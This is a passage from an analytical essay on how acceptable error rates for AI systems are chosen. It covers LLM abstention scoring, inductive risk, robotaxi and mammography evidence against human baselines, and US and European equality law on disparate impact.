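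*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. The models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment also showed that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed many errors. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With no penalty stated in the question, this lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, however, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

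An earlier attempt to train one model to follow different targets failed because the model behaved much the same whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause in the training algorithm, which compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If the answers include only two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a mistake counts the same at a target of 0.1 as at 0.9. He and colleagues removed the division and also scaled down all the rewards at high targets. The scaling keeps the penalties from dominating the training and leaves the break-even point unchanged.

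It partly worked. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still below the 90% target, and the results varied widely between subjects. The model met the targets on a test of school mathematics, but on a test of obscure facts its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 45 for a model that was wrong every time.

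*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule. At a target of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The paper cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model correctly estimates its chances of being right, which is the calibration problem again.

### Whether choosing a threshold is a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". If Rudner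 is right, whoever sets a decision threshold, including one for a language model, makes an ethical judgement, even if the threshold looks like a technical setting.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. The cost of being wrong about a vaccine's safety depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis that it is safe doesn't specify. Elkan similarly recommends training a model on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probabilities in a separate step.

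Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and that hypothesis could also be wrong. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) adds that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and that the people who later make decisions never see most of those choices. With a cancer classifier, for example, somebody has to decide whether borderline tumours in the training data count as cancer. Counting them raises the probabilities the model gives to similar tumours, so a worry about missed cancers can affect those probabilities before anyone has written down a cost.

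In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to a defender of value-free risk assessment. They argue that better formal methods cannot remove these judgements, because scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Supporters of explicit costs can accept most of this. Their best reply is that every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. A default of 50% implies that both errors are equally bad, and the British police chiefs who reversed their threshold change also implicitly judged the two errors. Patients and regulators can at least dispute a written ratio of 50 to 1. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and wrote that making them unconsciously leaves part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control". The reply is convincing for the threshold but does little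 about the borderline tumours, because a published cost ratio doesn't show how somebody labelled the training data.

### When the two errors fall on different people

A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy bears the risks of both a needless procedure and a missed cancer. In many other uses of AI, the two kinds of error harm different people, and adding up the costs treats harm to one person as if a benefit to someone else could cancel it.

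Age checks are a clear case. Some websites have to keep out children, and software can estimate a visitor's age from a camera image. A false positive blocks an adult, and a false negative lets in a child whom the law is supposed to protect. McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, puts the harm of false positives mainly on users, and that of false negatives mainly on the website operator and, in theory, society. (Later in the paper the two labels swap places. A team that did this in a specification could attach each cost to the wrong error.)

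McIlroy-Young predicts that the software will wrongly block members of minorities and poorer users more often, partly because they may have worse cameras and lighting. The prediction is based on experience with face recognition and remote exam supervision, and the paper doesn't measure error rates for age checks. But the expected-cost rule could produce this result even with perfectly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a quarter of a site's visitors are under age, and letting in a child is four times as bad as blocking an adult. Under this rule, the site should block anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a child. If an image is too dark to reveal anything, the best estimate is the base rate of 25%, so the site blocks every adult with a bad enough camera, on every visit, while letting in adults with good cameras.

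One reply is to assign a higher cost to repeated errors against the same person, because being shut out of a site for good is worse than one failed attempt. Another is to have the system abstain when the image is unclear and ask for an identity document. That would probably help more, though it moves the burden to adults who have no document or don't want to show it to a website. Both replies leave open who should choose the costs. An operator that expects large fines for admitting children and loses little by turning away an adult will set a low threshold if it counts only its own costs. Its calculation will be correct but will omit most of the harm to the adults.

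### Harms that resist pricing

Some critics doubt that anyone can supply the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, argues that the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

The usual answer is that nobody needs to measure the harms of the two kinds of error separately. A doctor can ask a man how high his risk of prostate cancer would have to be before he would want a biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that if he says 20%, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the calculation in reverse, starting with a ratio of four and arriving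 at a threshold of 20%.

This works well for a man deciding about his own body, but much less well for wrongful punishment, where the official who names the threshold is unlikely to be the person who goes to prison. Some people would refuse to name any ratio there. If they mean that punishing an innocent person is infinitely bad, the formula gives a threshold of 100%. No evidence is ever that good, so the system would never act, which amounts to banning it for that use.

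Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They instead use openly stated targets, even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary or random. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which has to test whether a model can follow a target. But a model's success at a target of 0.9 is no evidence that 0.9 is the right target for a question about, say, drug doses.

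### Unstable estimates

Even people who are willing to name a ratio may give a different one next week. The standard reply is to use a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tested a classifier on 569 samples, using a range of thresholds from 5% to 30% that was fixed in advance. A 5% threshold corresponds to a missed cancer being 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold to its being about 2.3 times as bad. The model did better than referring everybody or nobody over most of the range, so people who disagreed about the ratio could still agree to use the model if their ratios fell within that part of the range.

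The choice of setting for the screening programme depends even less on the ratio. The original setting is better than flagging nobody if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than the lower threshold up to a ratio of about 400. When the options are this far apart, a rough estimate of the ratio is enough, so someone who puts it at 20 should choose the same setting as someone who puts it at 300.

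If the ranking changes within the range, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to average net benefit over a bounded set of thresholds. The average still depends on the bounds chosen, which matters most when people disagree about values rather than facts. Treating wrongful punishment as twice as bad as failing to punish a guilty person gives a threshold of 67%, while treating it as 100 times as bad gives 99%. Better data on costs will not resolve a disagreement like this.

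## The view that a system need only fail less often than people do

People who cannot agree on how bad each error is may still agree to compare a system with whatever does the job now. Most of the jobs proposed for AI are already done by people, who make mistakes. Their failure rate, or that of the older process, is the human baseline. On this view, a system with a lower failure rate is acceptable, and keeping it out of use while waiting for a better one does harm.

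The case for this standard is clearest in driving. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or about 108 a day. If an automated fleet drove every mile and killed 10% fewer people, it would still kill more than 35,000 a year, and its crashes would be in the news constantly. Rejecting it would mean about 3,900 more deaths a year. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

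The argument also applies to justice. Suppose investigators wrongly accuse 300 benefit claimants a year, and software that catches just as many frauds would wrongly accuse 200. Keeping the investigators means 100 more innocent people are accused each year.

### The standard in law

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, considered licensing automated systems unjustifiable unless they promised less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". If the balance was positive, the commission did not consider risks that engineers cannot remove a reason to keep the cars off the road. It thought that introducing such systems might even be a moral duty, though it had doubts about forcing anyone to use them. It also wanted manufacturers to keep improving cars they had already sold, so being safer than human drivers would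 not end their obligations.

Britain set a higher standard than the ordinary driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. A similar United Nations regulation, adopted in June 2026, requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

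### Berry's version for software specifications

Nobody can write down exactly which images contain a stop sign, so there is no complete definition to check a classifier against. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry proposes measuring how well people do the same task. Experts classify a set of images and agree on the right answers, and Berry averages the experts' individual recall and precision against those answers. These "humanly achievable" values can then serve as the minimum for the software.

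The use determines how strictly each minimum applies. In Berry's example, 200 of 1,000 images contain stop signs. The software returns 400 images, of which 190 contain stop signs, so its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. If the purpose is to collect training images, the low precision hardly matters, because a person can check 400 images faster than 1,000. Nobody has time to check in a moving car, and a car that brakes for imaginary stop signs may be hit from behind, so both values have to match the human ones.

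Berry guesses that people would score about 99% on both measures. If that is right, the software fails even at collecting training images, because a checker can discard the wrong images but cannot recover the 10 the software missed.

Berry also assumes that a car with human-level recall and precision will have no more accidents than a human driver. That doesn't follow, because misses that count equally can carry different risks. A driver might miss a sign hidden by leaves at a quiet junction, while software might miss a clearly visible one on a busy road. Berry leaves some other cases to engineering judgement, such as a system that falls just short of one minimum but beats all the others.

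### How many miles a proof takes

Deaths are so rare per mile that a test drive can hardly measure them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the distance in 2016, when the latest US figure was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, *n* miles without a death put the upper bound on the death rate at about 3/*n*. Setting that bound equal to the human rate gives

*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

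Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 250 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only put a ceiling on it, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles.

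Most good systems would also fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of passing, a fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that manufacturers show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, but only broad use produces enough miles to show this for deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly all of them after it opened to the public. Even that distance doesn't prove a lower death rate, because the calculation requires that nobody died and the national rate also covers motorcycles,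 lorries and freeways.

British officials faced the same problem. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, rejects a numerical target because British trials will be too small to test one and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is in use. The draft instead lists behaviours that an examiner can test before release, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This approach assumes that good behaviour leads to fewer casualties, which the annual monitoring required by the Act will have to check.

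### The robotaxi record

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be informative. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

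Crash rates were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22%, including the doubtful ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

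About half the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which partly explains the lower injury rate. The rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where there were only two crashes. None of the crashes was fatal, but this means little because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered more miles. Over those 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the British consultation. By June 2026, Waymo put the reduction at 95%, which works out to about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58.

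The reduction was 82% for injuries of any severity. The comparison group is drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but it does not cover other companies' cars. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival that has since closed, but could not calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s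 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the current data system inadequate for monitoring a large-scale expansion. A requirement that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers cannot be tested unless it also requires operators to disclose their mileage.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Robotaxis and human drivers make different trips, and no adjustment removes that difference completely. Medical researchers can avoid the problem by assigning patients at random. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

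*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

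| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than radiologists did without AI, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% less reading. Because it did at least as well on both kinds of error, nobody needed to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. Had false positives also risen by 29%, the comparison with radiologists couldn't have shown whether finding more cancers justified the extra false alarms.

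The result for interval cancers is weaker because the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed only to show that AI support was not much worse, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support passed. That margin is itself an acceptable failure rate. At the ordinary rate of 1.76 per 1,000, it would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. No trial can prove exact equality, so anyone who requires a system to be "no worse than people" has to choose such a margin.

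Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have come to light before the next screening, and it will take longer to establish how much the women gained from earlier detection. The trial supports radiologists working with this software, but it didn't test the software alone.

### Which human?

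The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which drunkenness was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes. If sober drivers did nearly all the driving and had the other 59%, their death rate would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and showing that a system matches that rate would take roughly 470 million miles without a death. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a system "safe", because their benchmark reflects how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive.

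The law commissions that advised the British government offered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The government chose "careful and competent", and under its draft principles the comparison data should come from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the same phrase more strictly, as a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

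Defenders of an average-driver standard can reply that the number of lives saved depends on who would otherwise have been driving. A robotaxi has to drive much better to improve safety when it replaces a careful taxi driver than when it takes home a drunk man who would have driven himself. The average is a reasonable approximation when the mix of drivers is unknown, and waiting for a car that beats an expert prolongs average human driving. British officials rejected a standard above "careful and competent" partly because they feared this delay, although they also cited a survey suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

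That reply is persuasive when deciding whether to allow a system at all, but it is a poor reason to settle for the human average, particularly for a company whose cars already beat that average by a wide margin.

### Errors that every copy shares

Under a standard based on average failure rates, a system whose failures all happen at once can count as being as safe as one whose failures are spread out. This matters because human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, while copies of the same software share every flaw. If 10,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of a serious crash in a year, there will be about 100 crashes, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme example, that a fleet of 10,000 identical cars has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that makes all of them crash. The fleet also averages 100 crashes a year, but all 10,000 cars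 crash together, and there is an 82% chance that none will crash in the first 20 years.

The German commission warned that connected traffic systems could suffer accidental failures or hacking on a large scale. It set a limit on the worst event, separate from the balance of risks, by considering automated driving justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not lastingly shatter public confidence in road transport.

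The best reply is that a single software fix can correct a shared flaw across the whole fleet, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. CBT News, which covers the car trade, mentions a string of recent recalls at Waymo. These fit both sides of the argument, because the cars had faults in common and the company had a way to correct them together. But each update also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because slightly different software drove them. Releasing an update to a few cars first would limit the damage from a bad one.

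Machines also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, an error that most human drivers would probably have avoided. Total crash rates don't show such differences, so a specification should also compare crashes by type. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

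Systems that make different mistakes can catch more cases when used together. Berry describes a medical start-up with several programs, each of which finds at most half of the true cases. They find mostly different ones, so running them all might find more than people do. Running two copies of the same program would add nothing. For the same reason, a hospital that uses AI alongside a radiologist may catch more cases than either would alone, but a country that relied on one program everywhere would miss the same kind of tumour in every hospital.

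### Groups that the average hides

Suppose that motorists suffer 90% of road injuries and cyclists 10%. If automated cars halve the injuries to motorists but increase those to cyclists by 50%, total injuries fall by 40%. The cars then do better than human drivers overall, even though cyclists are worse off.

The IIHS results left this possibility open. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, with a confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo has since driven more miles, and it reports nine crashes with injured cyclists by June 2026, where average drivers would have had 65.

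The obvious remedy is to apply the baseline to each group separately. The German commission took a similar approach to unavoidable accidents, where it thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. The British draft is less strict. According to its accompanying text, no group will be made less safe for the sake of the overall improvement, but the principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk, which seems to permit a proportionate one. Separate baselines also need far more data, as the example of the three cyclists shows, and somebody has to decide which groups to count.

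### When the baseline is biased

Berry proposes treating what people do in practice as correct, "while trying to avoid bias", but gives no method for avoiding it. If the experts who compile the answer key for testing diagnostic software all tend to overlook the same illness in women, the key will record their misses as correct answers. Software that copies the experts will then score close to 100%, while software that finds the illness will lose marks for false positives.

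This is less of a problem for crashes and cancers, which happen whatever the experts think. The MASAI researchers could count cancers that screening had missed because many of them were found later. Fraud investigations are much harder to check. If investigators mostly look into claims from one neighbourhood, they will find most of their fraud there, and nobody will learn how much they missed elsewhere. A developer could check a random sample of claims from all neighbourhoods, which would measure the investigators' errors as well as the software's.

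Critics charge that the human baseline excuses bias. Its supporters can fairly reply that the alternative is biased investigators, and that rejecting software that is somewhat less unfair than they are leaves the greater unfairness in place. This reply holds only if somebody has measured how unfairly both the software and the investigators treat each group. Even then, it gives a claimant whom the software wrongly accuses no reason to accept the remaining unfairness when a better system is achievable.

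## The view that equality law limits how unequal the errors may be

On this view, a system that is useful overall is unacceptable if its burdens fall mainly on people of one race, sex or age and whoever uses it cannot justify the difference, whether or not anyone intended it. Equality law can make benefits software unlawful if it wrongly accuses one ethnic group more often than another, even if it is fairer than the investigators it replaced. A model trained on a company's past hires can repeat a pattern of exclusion that no manager wants or has noticed, and a law against deliberate discrimination alone would give rejected applicants no remedy.

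American lawyers call a neutral practice with this effect disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination. Neither body of law sets a maximum error rate.

### Disparate impact in three steps

The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on job discrimination, although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

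A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). With software that ranks job applicants, they would work like this:

1. The rejected applicants show that the ranking causes a disparity between groups. Pointing to an unbalanced workforce isn't enough, because they have to identify the practice responsible.
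2. The employer shows that the ranking is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with a study in which people with high scores turned out to be better workers.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

The first step is about outcomes, so errors matter mainly at the second step. A score that predicts performance well for men but badly for women is hard to defend as job-related for women.

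The third step could be powerful against AI, because developers can often train several models that are equally accurate overall but reject different people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have a duty to search for the less discriminatory models. Rejected applicants can hardly do this search themselves, since they have neither the model nor the data.

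### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures set a numerical threshold for the first step. Under the rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The tool would have to select at least 48% of women to meet it.

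Failing doesn't make the tool unlawful, and passing is no safe harbour. The Guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones not to count if the numbers are small. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. (The EEOC is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. It removed the document from its website in January 2025.)

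The rule counts selections, not errors, so a tool can pass it perfectly while making far more mistakes about one group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Able to do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 100 | 100 |
| Selected and able to do the job | 90 | 60 |
| Able to do the job but rejected | 10% | 40% |

The selection ratio is 1, yet the tool misses capable women four times as often as capable men. Conversely, if 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women can do the job, a tool that makes no mistakes has a ratio of 0.75 and fails.

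The rule also gives odd results when the harm is rare. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 8% in another. It clears 98% and 92% of them, a ratio of 0.94, so it easily passes even though it wrongly flags people in the second group four times as often. A team that copied the rule from hiring into a fraud specification would set almost no limit on how unequal these errors could be.

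Small samples can make the ratio misleadingly high or low. If a tool selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. Even if the tool gave everyone the same chance, a gap of three or more people would arise more than 40% of the time. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,600 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.92, which passes, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten million times. US courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

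### Proportionality in Europe

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Under the EU's race equality directive of 2000, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judges applying this proportionality test ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the practice achieves it and whether something less harmful would do. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test.

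The British case *Seymour-Smith* shows how much the law leaves to judges. Workers needed two years' service before they could complain of unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition in 1985. The ratio is 0.89, which would pass the American rule. In 1999 the European Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerably smaller share of women, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the gap was big enough to need justification, and then that the government had justified it.

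British claimants also don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages them. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants from ethnic minorities passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the disparity was enough to require a justification from the employer. This rule matters for AI because a rejected applicant can rarely find out why a model produces a disparity.

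Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this law can't be turned into code. A programmer would need to know which groups to compare, within which population, how large a disadvantage counts and what evidence proves it. European judges have settled these points case by case, and not always consistently. The researchers see this flexibility as a strength, because it lets the law respond to context and to changing ideas of equality. A developer who picked one fairness metric and automated it would be making a decision that belongs to the courts.

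They do see a role for statistics as evidence, and propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose 400 women and 100 men apply for a job that accepts 10% of each, and 100 women and 400 men apply for another that accepts 60% of each. Overall, women make up 62% of rejections and only 29% of acceptances, which looks very unfair. Within each job, however, their share of rejections equals their share of acceptances.

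Whether to separate the two jobs is a legal question, because separating them would hide discrimination if the company had steered women towards the job with few vacancies. The statistic can inform a judge, but someone still has to choose what to condition it on.

The argument is convincing about final legal verdicts, but it gives limited help to a developer who has to release a system before any judge has reviewed it. That developer needs a provisional limit and can treat it as evidence of taking the problem seriously, knowing that a court may disagree.

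### The duty to find out: Bridges

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, also requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality, even before anyone proves discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, relied on this duty when he challenged South Wales Police for scanning crowds in Cardiff with live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on this and other grounds.

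The court found that the force had never done enough to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal what was in its training data. The judges thought the refusal understandable, but held that it didn't relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. They also rejected the argument that having an officer check each match before acting was enough. A human check may catch some errors, but it doesn't show whether the software makes more of them for one group.

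The force also lacked the figures to work this out from its own deployments. To protect privacy, it deleted the data of passers-by who triggered no alert, so it didn't know how many people of each race and sex the cameras had scanned. A controlled test with volunteers avoids that problem, which is one reason the National Physical Laboratory's later tests were useful.

*Bridges* requires a public body to find out whether error rates differ between groups, but it doesn't limit how large the difference may be. A police force that measured a large difference, considered it seriously and kept its setting might well satisfy the equality duty. The people affected would then have to bring a claim for indirect discrimination, in which the force would need to justify the difference itself. The equality duty also doesn't bind ordinary private companies.

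### The federal retreat in the United States

The US government has moved against disparate impact since April 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to assess pending lawsuits and existing settlements that relied on the theory, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on recipients of federal money. The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

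The Office of Legal Counsel made the legal case for the retreat in an opinion issued on 9 June 2026. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice has a worse effect on some protected group, so employers who are liable for such effects have a strong incentive to avoid them by choosing people by race, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should be used only to detect intentional discrimination.

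It therefore reads all three steps in the employer's favour. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that any alternative would work equally well, including on cost. At the second step, employers need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Under that reading, a ranking tool with a selection ratio of 0.75 and only a weak link to job performance would probably be lawful. Under the 1978 Guidelines, by contrast, the employer should validate such a tool with evidence, and one type of validation study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

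The worry about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has expressed it too. But the office's remedy fits awkwardly with the statute, which requires the employer to demonstrate "business necessity". If a practice need only be convenient or helpful, the word "necessity" has almost no effect. The office also has to explain why the employer lost in *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. It answers that the company had segregated its jobs by race, so there was at least a serious risk that it intended to discriminate.

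The opinion doesn't change what workers can do in court. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, because the opinion lacks the force of law. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can also still bring claims under state law.

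Meanwhile, the EEOC voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission said in its agenda that it expected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

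Another proposal would end the reports that employers file on the race and sex of their workforce. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate-impact analysis. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that the data can help employers defend themselves as well as help workers sue. Without it, both sides would find it harder to establish whether a disparity exists.

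### Private lawsuits and local laws

Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal agencies are withdrawing. The most important one about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the hiring-software company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

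Workday wasn't the employer for any of those jobs. In 2024 a federal judge nevertheless allowed Mobley to sue it as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In June 2026 she allowed further claims to proceed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

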